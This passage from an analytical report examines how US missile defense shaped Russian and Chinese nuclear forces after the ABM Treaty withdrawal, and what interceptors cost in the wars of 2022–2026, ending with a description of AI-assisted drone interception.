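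The decision still affects the Russian force. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs carrying about 892 deployed warheads. START II would have limited the same missiles to one warhead each, or 324 in total. About 207 of the missiles are Yars, a multiple-warhead version of the single-warhead Topol-M that Russia began deploying around 2010. Silo-based missiles that carry several warheads each are bad for crisis stability because an attacker can destroy several warheads with one or two of its own, which gives the owner a reason to launch early.

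### What the United States built

The Pentagon put its first interceptors into silos in Alaska in 2004, and since 2017 it has had 44 in Alaska and California. They have hit their targets in just over half of tests. Moric notes that all the successful intercepts of ICBM targets took place in daylight, and that no target carried more than one warhead, took evasive action or jammed the interceptor.

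Reif and Bugos (2021), in *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion*, put the price of the newest existing interceptors at $90 million to $100 million each. The Pentagon had planned to fit them with a better kill vehicle, the part that hits the warhead, but canceled that project in 2019 after spending $1.2 billion. It then began work on a new missile, the Next Generation Interceptor, at an estimated cost of nearly $18 billion. Most of that is for development, and the 21 operational missiles would cost $111 million each to buy. In 2021 the Pentagon hoped to start deploying them in fiscal 2028 alongside the existing interceptors, for a total of about 64.

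The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* estimates a similar price for expanding the existing force. Adding 40 interceptors and their silos in Alaska would cost about $5 billion, or $125 million per interceptor. A new site with 20 interceptors would cost about $4 billion, or $200 million per interceptor.

According to the most recent New START data that Kristensen and colleagues cite, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, about 35 for every US interceptor. If the US fired four interceptors at each warhead, as its planners assumed around 2000, 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads and 64 could engage 16. Engaging the ten warheads on a single Russian heavy missile would take 40 interceptors.

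The defense would also stop few Russian warheads after an American first strike. If the strike destroyed nine-tenths of Russia's deployed warheads, about 155 would remain, and the 44 interceptors could engage 7 percent of them. The strike would have to destroy about 99 percent of the deployed warheads to leave few enough for the interceptors to handle. Russian planners could not reasonably conclude that the existing system threatens their country's second-strike capability.

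Russia has more reason to worry about the missile defenses the United States could add than about those it already has. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that all 94 of the Navy's Aegis ships expected in 2029 could be capable of missile defense at no cost beyond existing plans. In November 2020 the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor these ships carry, hit an ICBM target for the first time. Reif and Bugos report that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, described the test conditions as highly favorable. The office also found that the software that plans shots for the Alaska interceptors did not account for other interceptor systems. Better battle management could fix that weakness. Ships can also carry far more interceptors than the silos hold, and no treaty has limited the number of interceptors since 2002.

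Moric and colleagues estimated what it would cost to build up such a defense against Russia or China. They assumed that an ICBM, with its silo and upkeep, costs the attacker $42 million, that a Next Generation Interceptor costs $487 million, and that a ship-based interceptor costs $60 million, including its share of the ship's radar and launcher. The defender fires, checks which warheads it hit, and fires again until it has stopped 90 percent of them. In the best case for the defender, where each missile carries five warheads and no decoys and 90 percent of interceptors hit, the United States would spend $8 for every dollar the attacker spends. With two decoys per warhead and a hit rate of 50 percent, it would spend $70 for every dollar.

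These ratios are too high as measures of marginal cost, because $487 million is close to the average cost of an interceptor including development, and the purchase price is $111 million, less than a quarter as much. Even if the ship-based interceptors became cheaper by the same factor, which is a generous assumption, the ratios would still be about 2 and 16. The model also leaves out the cost of sensors. The defense therefore fails Nitze's test on every set of assumptions, but in the best case it comes much closer to passing than under Moric's figures.

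### The weapons Putin presented in March 2018

On March 1, 2018, Putin presented six new weapons to the Russian parliament and said that Russia had been working on advanced arms since the United States left the ABM Treaty. Four of the six could reach the United States: the Avangard glide vehicle, the Sarmat ICBM, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile.

Of the new weapons, Avangard has the best-documented history. It grew out of the Soviet Albatros glider, which, according to Podvig, flew in 1990, 1991 and 1992 and not again until February 2004. Russia then described it as part of its response to American missile defense plans. The interceptors in Alaska and California can hit targets only in space, so a vehicle gliding through the upper atmosphere passes below their reach, and its turns keep defenders from predicting where it will land.

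The first Avangard missiles went on duty in December 2019. *Current status* (2026), a page on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website, lists 12 of them as of January 2026. Each is a Soviet SS-19 missile that used to carry six warheads and now carries one glider. Russia has thus given up capacity for about 60 warheads to get 12 that existing US interceptors cannot reach. Britain made a similar trade with its Chevaline upgrade.

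Russia began developing Sarmat, a liquid-fueled missile meant to replace the SS-18, around 2011. It beats defenses mostly by numbers, since it can probably carry up to ten warheads along with decoys. Russian commanders also say it can fly over the South Pole, which would bring its warheads in from a direction the main US missile defense radars do not face. Kristensen and colleagues suspect the very long range serves public relations more than military need.

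Development of Russia's Sarmat ICBM has gone badly. Russia first planned to deploy it in 2018 by one account, or in 2020 according to The War Zone's *Russia plans to deploy Sarmat ICBM operationally later this year*. A test in September 2024 wrecked the launch silo, and Hancock (2026), in *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts*, reports that leaked documents confirm repeated delays. After a successful test on May 12, 2026, the second in four years, Putin said the missile would go on combat duty by the end of the year (The Moscow Times, *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026*, 2026).

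Russia may already have put its Sarmat ICBM into service. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies of June images of a silo at Uzhur in Siberia. The images show a loading vehicle with its platform raised and empty, and a crane of the kind that Russian crews use to install warheads. The analysts concluded that crews may have loaded a Sarmat, but no image shows the missile. Russia usually requires three successful launches before it deploys an ICBM, and outsiders know of only two. The last Soviet version of the SS-18 had 20, according to Arms Control Today's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*.

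Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal city. No missile defense can stop it because it stays underwater. The Russian government has not said when work began. Construction of the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry it, began in 2014, according to a Russian state media report (Belkin 2026, *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море*), so designers were probably working on the torpedo before then. Russia tested Poseidon in October 2025, but as of March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues did not think it was operational. The Khabarovsk was on sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen 2026). Another submarine, the Belgorod, entered service in 2022. Each can reportedly carry six Poseidons, and Russia plans three or four such submarines,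 which would carry 18 to 24 torpedoes in total.

Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small reactor that would let it fly for many hours. It could stay low, go around radars and approach from any direction. Interceptors that work in space cannot reach it, but fighters or short-range air defenses could shoot it down if they found it, because it flies much more slowly than a ballistic missile. Test flights were under way by 2017, so development must have started some years earlier. Nearly a dozen tests failed, and an attempt to recover one missile from the sea killed seven people in 2019. In October 2025 Russia announced a flight of 14,000 km. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported in August that two aircraft used to track missile tests had arrived at the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. Kristensen and colleagues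 found that only four of nine suspected launcher garages were complete in March 2026 at a likely deployment site north of Moscow.

### Did the withdrawal cause them?

In September 2020 Putin said that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had forced Russia to start developing hypersonic weapons. This is false for Avangard. Its predecessor, the Albatros glider, flew 12 years before the withdrawal, and the designers of Albatros had proposed it partly to get an ICBM project of their own.

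A weaker version of Putin's claim fits the dates better. Russia did not fly the glider for 12 years, then tested it again 20 months after the United States left the treaty. The Soviet plan to hold countermeasures in reserve for a US withdrawal also supports this version. Russia could not have afforded much before about 2000, so its economic recovery may explain part of the timing. But the recovery does not explain why Russia spent the money on a glider instead of more ordinary warheads.

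Avangard's basing also suggests that Russia built the glider mainly to get past missile defenses. Russia put it in old silos whose locations the United States has known for decades. A glider there is no harder to destroy before launch than the missile it replaced, but it is much harder to intercept. Russian officials have long worried that accurate American conventional weapons could destroy their missiles on the ground, but a country acting mainly on that fear would put its new weapons on trucks or submarines.

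The claim that the withdrawal caused these weapons is weakest for Sarmat. The SS-18s it replaces began entering service in 1988 and are at the end of their lives, and the factory that built them is in Ukraine. Russia would have had to build a successor or give up heavy missiles whatever the United States did. The new force would also be about the same size. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 40 SS-18s remain, able to carry up to 400 warheads, and that Sarmat could fill up to 46 silos and carry about 460. Nikolai Sokov, a specialist on Russian nuclear policy cited by Arms Control Today, thinks Moscow will stick with the program despite its failures because the military wants to keep two missile design centers competing. The United States may have influenced Sarmat's range and decoys, but probably not the decision to build it.

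Poseidon and Burevestnik supplement Russia's existing weapons. They are slower than ballistic missiles, and their reactors make them more dangerous to test and store. Their main advantage is that defenses against ballistic missiles cannot stop them. American engineers worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile from 1957 to 1964, but the United States dropped it partly because ICBMs could reach their targets faster and faced no defense. A state that expects its ICBMs to face a serious defense one day has a reason to revive the idea.

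The ideas behind the weapons are old, however. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he had suggested a giant nuclear torpedo for attacking ports in the early 1960s, when the United States had no missile defense. Kristensen and colleagues list prestige as a possible motive, along with parity with the United States, weak conventional forces and a long-held belief that American defenses will one day undermine Russia's ability to retaliate. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses the bureaucratic politics that could be behind the missile and the odd choice of a deployment site beside a national warhead depot and near large cities. A fixed site next to a depot is an obvious target, so fear of attack on the ground explains Burevestnik no better than it explains Avangard.

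Russia is also working on a less exotic countermeasure. Kristensen and colleagues describe the Yars-M missile, whose warheads would each have their own small engine. Like the modular SS-18 that Soviet engineers sketched in 1987, it would split into separate targets earlier than an ordinary missile does. The Yars-M is probably years from deployment, but its design makes little sense except against a defense that attacks missiles early in flight, and the United States had no such defense when Russia began developing the missile.

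The main difficulty for the action-reaction claim after 2002 is that Russian officials were responding to a defense much larger than the one in Alaska and California. Weapons take a long time to develop, so it was reasonable to plan for a larger future defense. But this also makes the claim hard to test, since a government can justify almost any new weapon by pointing to a defense that does not yet exist.

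### Russian warheads since 2002

If the withdrawal had set off a buildup, the number of deployed warheads should have risen. The table uses three kinds of count. The estimate for about 2006 comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*, which describes that number as the lowest since the mid-1970s. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and counted each bomber as one warhead. The 2025 figure, from the Federation of American Scientists (2025), includes weapons stored at bomber bases.

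| Date | Russian deployed strategic warheads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 5,000 | Outside estimates at the time |
| About 2006 | about 3,500 | Estimate |
| February 2011 | 1,537 | New START declaration |
| September 2016 | 1,796 | New START declaration |
| September 2022 | 1,549 | New START declaration |
| 2025 | 1,718 | Estimate, including bomber weapons |

Some of the drop before 2011 comes from the change in counting, but most of it is real. The total peaked in 2016, while Russia was loading new missiles faster than it retired old ones, and was back near the cap before the February 2018 deadline. The apparent rise since 2022 also comes mostly from how warheads are counted. The 2025 figure includes about 200 weapons at Russia's bomber bases, and counting each of its roughly 60 bombers as one warhead would lower that figure to about 1,580. *Current status* gives about 1,530 for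 January 2026.

So Russia did not respond to the withdrawal with more warheads, and the critics who expected a numerical race with Russia were wrong. The steady count after 2011 is weaker evidence of this than the earlier decline, because New START capped the number. Russia could probably have deployed many more. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that it could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. New START expired in February 2026, although Russian officials said they would keep to its limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

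American missile defenses may have kept the number of deployed strategic warheads from falling further. In June 2013 President Barack Obama proposed cutting them by up to a third, to about 1,000 on each side. Russia declined and gave missile defense as one of its reasons. With fewer warheads, the same defense could intercept a larger share of those that survive a first strike, so the objection was consistent with Russia's other complaints. But Russian officials also cited American conventional weapons and the arsenals of other nuclear states, so it is unclear whether Russia would have accepted the cut if there had been no interceptors in Alaska.

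There is better evidence that the withdrawal changed the kinds of weapons Russia built. It ended what was left of START II, so Russia could keep multiple warheads on its land-based missiles, and it probably helped revive the Albatros glider. It is also a plausible reason for Poseidon and Burevestnik, though prestige and bureaucratic interests may have mattered as much. The effect is small in numbers, since in late 2026 Russia has about a dozen Avangards, perhaps a first few Sarmats, and no Poseidons or Burevestniks known to be in service.

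Russia's new weapons have a larger effect on arms control. New START covered Avangard, because the glider rides on an ICBM, and it would have covered Sarmat. It did not cover nuclear torpedoes or ground-launched cruise missiles of intercontinental range, so Russia could have built any number of those without violating the treaty.

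## China's nuclear buildup and US missile defense

After the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia built new kinds of weapons but did not add warheads. China has done both. Its stockpile grew from roughly 235 warheads in 2002 to about 620 in 2026, and since 2020 it has been building some 350 new missile silos. Chinese officials and scholars had complained about American missile defenses for years before that, so China appears to fit the action-reaction claim better than any other country, although several other explanations also fit.

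### Why a small force is more exposed

If a country had 20 single-warhead missiles that could reach the United States, as China did until the mid-2000s, and an American first strike destroyed 80 percent of them, four warheads would remain. The 44 interceptors in Alaska and California are enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads, so they could engage all the survivors. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, independent of the others, each warhead has a 6.25 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of the four does is about 23 percent. With 40 missiles, eight warheads would survive the strike, and the chance that at least one gets through would still be only about 40 percent.

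In both cases the defense cuts the expected retaliation by 94 percent. Against a country with 400 warheads, the same strike would leave 80. The interceptors could engage only 11 of those, so at least 69 would arrive, and the defense would cut the expected retaliation by about 13 percent.

These figures hold only if the defense can tell warheads from decoys. If each of the eight surviving missiles also released one convincing decoy, the interceptors would face 16 objects and could engage only 11. Good decoys can therefore restore much of a small nuclear state's lost ability to retaliate, provided the state trusts them to work.

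China lived with a vulnerable nuclear force for decades. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modeled a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in every case. Chinese leaders in the 1980s thought they could deter an enemy as long as it doubted that it could destroy every Chinese missile. *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (Zhao 2020) cites interviews in which Chinese experts said that China's standard for how certain retaliation must be had since changed. Vulnerability alone therefore does not explain the buildup, and either the American threat grew or Chinese leaders became less willing to live with it.

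### What China has built

| Date | Estimated Chinese warheads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 235 | Outside estimate, made later |
| Mid-2000s | about 200 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2020 | low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2020 | about 320 | Outside estimate |
| 2022 | more than 400 | Pentagon |
| 2023 | more than 500 | Pentagon |
| 2024 | more than 600 | Pentagon |
| 2026 | about 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |

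China's nuclear stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020 by the Pentagon's count and nearly doubled by outside estimates. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) reach their latest figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles.

The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China's warhead production had slowed, but it still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. American forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times the real number. More recent forecasts have been too low. The general then in charge of US nuclear forces said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate" (quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment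 of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*).

The largest change is in silos. In 2021 researchers using satellite images found three silo fields in China's northern deserts, where construction had begun in 2020. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. China is also adding 30 silos for the DF-5, its old liquid-fueled ICBM, which would bring its total to 48. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos, although Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

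China also has missiles with multiple warheads. The DF-5B, which the Pentagon first reported in 2015, can carry up to five. The DF-41, a truck-mounted missile in service since 2020, can carry up to three, and China has about 28 launchers for it.

In July 2021 China tested a hypersonic glide vehicle that it first put into orbit. The vehicle flew about 40,000 km around the world in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. The Soviet Union had developed a similar weapon in the 1960s, called a fractional orbital bombardment system because the warhead comes down before completing an orbit. Such a weapon can approach the United States from the south, while American missile defenses mostly face north.

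China has six Type 094 submarines with 12 missiles each, and since 2021 it has kept at least one on patrol much of the time. It is replacing their JL-2 missiles, which have a range of 7,200 km, with JL-3s, which can fly about 10,000 km. In July 2026 it fired what was probably a JL-2 to its full range for the first time.

The Pentagon also thinks China is moving toward launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. China had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and its missile units practice such launches. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the same preparations would help China disperse its missiles in a crisis. They see little evidence that China has given up its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

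### The case for missile defense as the cause

Chinese experts usually name missile defense as their main worry. In 2019, Wu called it the biggest challenge to China's deterrent, and President Xi Jinping has repeatedly criticized American missile defenses since taking office in 2012. US officials say the system is meant to stop North Korean missiles. But North Korean and Chinese missiles would both fly toward the United States over the North Pacific, so interceptors placed to stop one country's missiles can also engage the other's.

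Chinese experts worry about new radars as well as new interceptors. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, explain that a balloon decoy only has to resemble a warhead from the side the radar sees, which for radars in Alaska is the front. In 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy THAAD, a defense against shorter-range missiles, in South Korea. Its radar would see Chinese warheads from behind as they flew toward the United States, and the back of a decoy may look quite different. China could make decoys that resemble warheads from both sides, but they would cost more.

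Li and Wu also describe how a radar's viewing angle affects interception. A radar is best at measuring an object's distance, while an interceptor's infrared sensor is best at measuring the object's direction. If both look along the warhead's path, the radar may identify the warhead but be unable to show the interceptor which point of light in its view to hit. A radar in Hawaii would view the path from the side and solve much of this problem. The United States planned one, but the project stalled.

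The best evidence that China is reacting to missile defense comes from predictions made before the new silos appeared. Wu (2015) wrote that if the United States improved or expanded its defenses, China would build more missiles able to reach it. The warning signs he listed were capable radars near China, more interceptors and better discrimination between warheads and decoys. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) likewise warned that American capabilities might push China to enlarge its force or adopt launch on warning. In 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy THAAD, and by 2017 the United States had raised its number of ground-based interceptors from 30 to 44.

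But those interceptors do not easily explain the scale of the buildup. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of China's missiles, China would need 160 single-warhead missiles to have 16 left, as many as the planned force of 64 interceptors could engage. By 2020 it had about 116 missiles able to reach the United States. It now has or is building 475 ICBM launchers. If each held a missile, 19 missiles would survive a strike that destroyed 96 percent of them.

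Like their Russian counterparts, Chinese planners may have been preparing for a much larger defense, such as one that added the Navy's ship-based interceptors. Golden Dome would be larger still, but the United States announced it in 2025, nearly five years after China started building the silos.

### Fear of a disarming strike

Fear of American offensive weapons explains the number of silos better than US missile defense does. The silos are about 3 km apart, so an attacker cannot destroy two with one warhead. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos would take 640 of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States. Empty silos would draw as many warheads as full ones if the attacker could not tell them apart. The silo fields are also beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

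A Jamestown Foundation analysis reports that Chinese analysts, worried about conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces, have called for a larger arsenal and even for loosening the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Li and Wu discuss a proposed American network of about 20 radar satellites that could follow trucks carrying missiles, with each satellite tracking a truck for more than ten minutes before the next took over. The United States has not deployed such a network, which would threaten the mobile missiles that China spent decades developing. Li and Wu also expect AI to help unmanned vessels hunt Chinese submarines.

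China's fears of a US first strike and of US missile defense are hard to separate, because the same interceptors matter more if a first strike leaves China with fewer warheads. China can therefore offset US defenses by protecting more of its missiles on the ground.

### Taiwan and limited nuclear war

China may also want to keep the United States from using nuclear threats in a war over Taiwan. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington research group, argues that the buildup is meant to prevent such coercion and is consistent with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) examined Chinese-language debates and found growing fear that the United States would use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a regional war. They attribute this fear to China's growing conventional strength in the region as well as to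 new American warheads. Chinese strategists expect the United States to rely more on nuclear weapons as it loses its conventional advantage.

The DF-26 missile supports this explanation. Its range of about 4,000 km covers Guam but not the continental United States. The Pentagon's count of DF-26 launchers rose from 18 in 2018 to 300 in 2025, although most probably have conventional missions. China has assigned roughly a fifth of its warheads to weapons that cannot reach the continental United States, including about 20 missiles for bombers, and US homeland missile defenses give it no reason to build these weapons.

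US regional missile defenses might weaken China's nuclear deterrent. Zhao pointed out in 2020 that China had more than 1,000 conventional missiles for use in the region but only dozens of nuclear ones. A defense able to stop a large conventional attack on an American base could also stop a small nuclear one.

### Xi, status and the missile forces

*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) gives the strongest argument against missile defense as the main cause of China's buildup. China did not rapidly expand its arsenal after Reagan announced SDI or after Bush left the ABM Treaty, and American defenses have improved gradually since then. If China were mainly concerned about interceptors, better decoys or maneuvering warheads would be a cheaper answer than hundreds of silos. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, Chinese nuclear experts, including military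 ones, were still saying that modest modernization was enough. The government did not blame the United States for the silos, and state media dismissed them as windmills.

Zhao traces the buildup to Xi. In December 2012, weeks after taking power, Xi told missile commanders to build a "powerful" force, a word earlier leaders had rarely used for that purpose. He made the missile force a full military service in 2015 and told its leaders in 2016 to speed up development. In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he ordered the military to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence. Zhao argues that Xi expected American hostility to grow as China became stronger, and thought a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise. According to Semafor, Zhao still argued in May 2026 that Chinese leaders believed looking weak would invite American pressure.

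Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. China did respond after 2002, though slowly, increasing its missiles able to reach the United States from about 20 to 116 by 2020. It was also much poorer in 1983 and 2002 than it is now, and its engineers had been working on the DF-31, its first solid-fueled ICBM, since the 1980s. The windmill story is weak evidence of motive, because a government reacting to missile defense would also want to hide silos until they held missiles. Xi's phrase for the missile force's role, "strategic counterbalance," didn't exclude missile defense as a motive either.

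The surprise of China's own experts is harder to dismiss. They had written about American interceptors for years and would have been the most likely to expect a buildup if interceptors required one. Their surprise shows that the decision came from above them, but not why it was made. Nobody has published Chinese files comparable to the Kataev papers on the Soviet response to SDI, so Zhao has to infer motives from speeches, military writings and private conversations.

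Bureaucratic momentum probably explains some details of the buildup. According to Zhao, Xi removed limits on the military's nuclear modernization, and his backing shields its decisions from outside review. China is still adding liquid-fueled DF-5s and building more Type 094 submarines, neither an obvious choice for surviving an attack. In 2024 American intelligence found that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. By then Xi had replaced the missile force's top commanders.

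### Which choices defenses explain

Missile defense best explains the features of China's weapons that would be nearly useless against an undefended target. Pentagon reports in the early 2010s listed decoys, radar-jamming chaff and maneuvering warheads among the ways China was working to get past defenses. Fravel and colleagues found that China also relies on anti-satellite, cyber and electronic weapons, which can target American missile defenses but could help in a conventional war as well.

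The DF-5B's multiple warheads are also good evidence that China is responding to US missile defense. China had few DF-5 silos, and an attacker could find them easily. Putting five warheads in one silo makes it a better target, so a country worried mainly about a first strike would avoid doing so. But if the US fired four interceptors at each warhead, a single surviving DF-5B could use up 20 of its 44 interceptors. China may also have wanted to save money, since adding warheads to an existing missile is cheaper than building new missiles.

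China's orbital glide vehicle is also consistent with a response to US missile defense, because it can avoid both the northern radars and the interceptors that work only in space. The Pentagon's 2022 report attributed its development partly to Chinese concern about missile defense and partly to a wish to match other countries' missile technology. The vehicle would also give the United States less warning, which is useful for a surprise attack but not for retaliation. American planners cannot tell from the test which purpose China intends.

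By contrast, the desert silos fit poorly with the idea that China is expanding its arsenal mainly to overwhelm US interceptors. Kristensen and colleagues expect the silos to hold DF-31-class missiles, which they count as carrying one warhead each. The multiple-warhead DF-41 would have been a more likely choice for that purpose. Launch on warning is primarily an answer to a first strike, but it would also weaken the defense. If China fired 400 warheads before the attack landed, the interceptors could engage less than 3 percent of them. Launching on warning would, however, raise the risk of nuclear war by false alarm.

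China's submarines are an even weaker fit as a response to US missile defense. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) found the Type 094 noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water, and expected missiles fired from China's coastal waters to face three layers of American interceptors. Submarines in the South Pacific could fire from a direction that US defenses do not cover, but the Type 094s would probably stay in protected waters near China in wartime.

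The evidence that China is reacting to missile defense is strong for the design of some of its weapons and mixed for their number. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* argues that China will keep developing such weapons with or without Golden Dome because it wants dominance rather than balance. The buildup began before Golden Dome, but that does not show that China was indifferent to defenses, because American interceptors had already been in Alaska for 16 years when it started.

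### China's own interceptors

China is developing missile defenses while criticizing American ones. It announced successful tests of a ground-based midcourse interceptor in 2010, 2013, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023, and said the tests were defensive and aimed at no country. Zhao judged in 2020 that China's defenses had only a modest effect on the balance with the United States.

China's own missile defense tests weaken its claim that missile defense is destabilizing in itself. They do not show that its fear of American defenses is insincere, since a country can want missile defenses and still fear a rival's. Some of the tests may also have been meant to develop anti-satellite weapons, which work much like missile defense interceptors. China described a July 2014 launch as a missile defense test, but the United States called it an anti-satellite test. Anti-satellite weapons could attack the satellites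 on which American missile defense depends.

China has missile defenses too, but American calls for a larger nuclear arsenal have mainly cited its silos rather than its interceptors. India, which has fewer than 200 warheads, would have more reason to worry about the interceptors than the United States, which has thousands. In March 2024 India tested its first missile with multiple warheads. These would help India get past Chinese interceptors, but they would also let each missile strike more targets.

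## Interception costs and AI in the wars of 2022–2026

Before 2022, most cost figures for missile defense came from studies and scripted tests. Since then, defenders have fired interceptors in large numbers in Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Middle East. The targets have been drones and missiles of less than intercontinental range, which are easier to hit than ICBMs. Even so, the fighting shows what interceptors cost in use, how fast stocks run down and how quickly attackers adapt.

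### Interceptors fired

In late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Over the next 15 months, US Navy ships fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles, 160 gun shells and about 20 other interceptors, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. Ships, aircraft and submarines together engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles. The admiral in charge of the surface fleet said ships fired about two rounds per incoming missile. An SM-2 costs about $2 million and an SM-6 about $5.3 million, so replacing all 200 would cost about $660 million.

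Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024 and about 550 in June 2025. During the 12 days of fighting in June, US forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-based SM-3s, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. Israel also fired its own Arrow interceptors. Israel's Defense Ministry put the success rate at 86 percent. Replacing the US interceptors would cost roughly $3 billion to $4.5 billion, depending mainly on the version of the SM-3.

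US forces used far more in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. The table covers the 39 days before the spring ceasefire. Its prices and quantities are CSIS estimates listed in Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026), and its recovery dates come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

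| Interceptor | Unit price | US stock before the war | Fired in 39 days | Stock back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3) | $3.9 million | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | After mid-2029 |
| THAAD | $15.5 million | 360 | 190–290 | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 | $28.7 million | 410 | 130–250 | Early 2029 |
| SM-6 | $5.3 million | 1,160 | 190–370 | Early 2029 |

Replacing the interceptors at these prices would cost $12 billion to $19 billion. The Wall Street Journal estimated that the defenders had fended off 1,700 missiles and drones, which Small Wars Journal considers low. The defense mostly worked, but some attacks got through and caused casualties and extensive damage to bases.

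After fighting resumed, CSIS analysts estimated in late July that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors (Stars and Stripes (2026)). They also raised their estimate of the prewar THAAD stock from 360 to 452, probably because newer budget documents included deliveries missing from the older ones.

Interceptor production cannot keep up with a war of this kind. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year, and about half go to other countries. US forces fired about 31 a day in the 39-day campaign, so each day used up about five weeks of American deliveries. Lockheed plans to make 2,000 of these Patriot interceptors a year by 2030 and to raise THAAD interceptor production from 96 a year to 400.

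### The cost of stopping one drone

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia builds its own version. The United States pays about $35,000 for each of its own copies, which is a reasonable stand-in for the attacker's cost.

Without decoys or orbiting interceptors, the cost-exchange ratio is the defender's spending per drone destroyed divided by the drone's $35,000 cost. A Shahed is slow enough that a crew can often see a miss and launch again. If each shot succeeds with probability k, the defender fires 1/k interceptors per kill on average.

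Ukraine has built small interceptor drones for this job, at a publicly reported price of roughly $2,000 to $5,000 each. Ukrainian officials reported that the country made about 100,000 in 2025 and was delivering about 1,500 a day to the armed forces by January 2026. In autumn 2025 officials put the success rate at about two-thirds, but it is unclear whether that counts every failed launch. The table therefore includes a much worse case, in which the interceptor costs $5,000 and only one launch in five succeeds.

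| Defender's weapon | Price | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Ratio to a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $3.9 million | 2 | $7.8 million | about 220 |
| SM-2 | $2 million | 2 | $4 million | about 110 |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 2 | $2.06 million | about 60 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | 1.5 | $3,750 | about 0.1 |
| Interceptor drone, worse case | $5,000 | 5 | $25,000 | about 0.7 |

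An interceptor drone costs $2,500, so destroying a target costs less than the target itself even if only one launch in 13 succeeds. These figures leave out radars, crews and launch sites, which make up a larger share of the total cost for a cheap weapon than for an expensive one. Still, interceptor drones are the clearest case since the 1960s of a defense that passes Nitze's cost test.

The United States rarely fired Patriots or SM-6s at cheap drones in 2026, though CSIS thinks the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. The United States did not have enough cheap interceptors, so it often used aircraft with guns or air-to-air missiles against the drones.

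### What AI adds to a cheap interceptor

A network of radars and thousands of cheap microphones detects an approaching drone. Software combines their data into a track on a shared map, and a commander assigns the target to a crew near its path. The crew launches a small, fast interceptor drone and flies it toward the track until the target appears on its camera. The pilot steers by video until the interceptor rams the target or explodes beside it.

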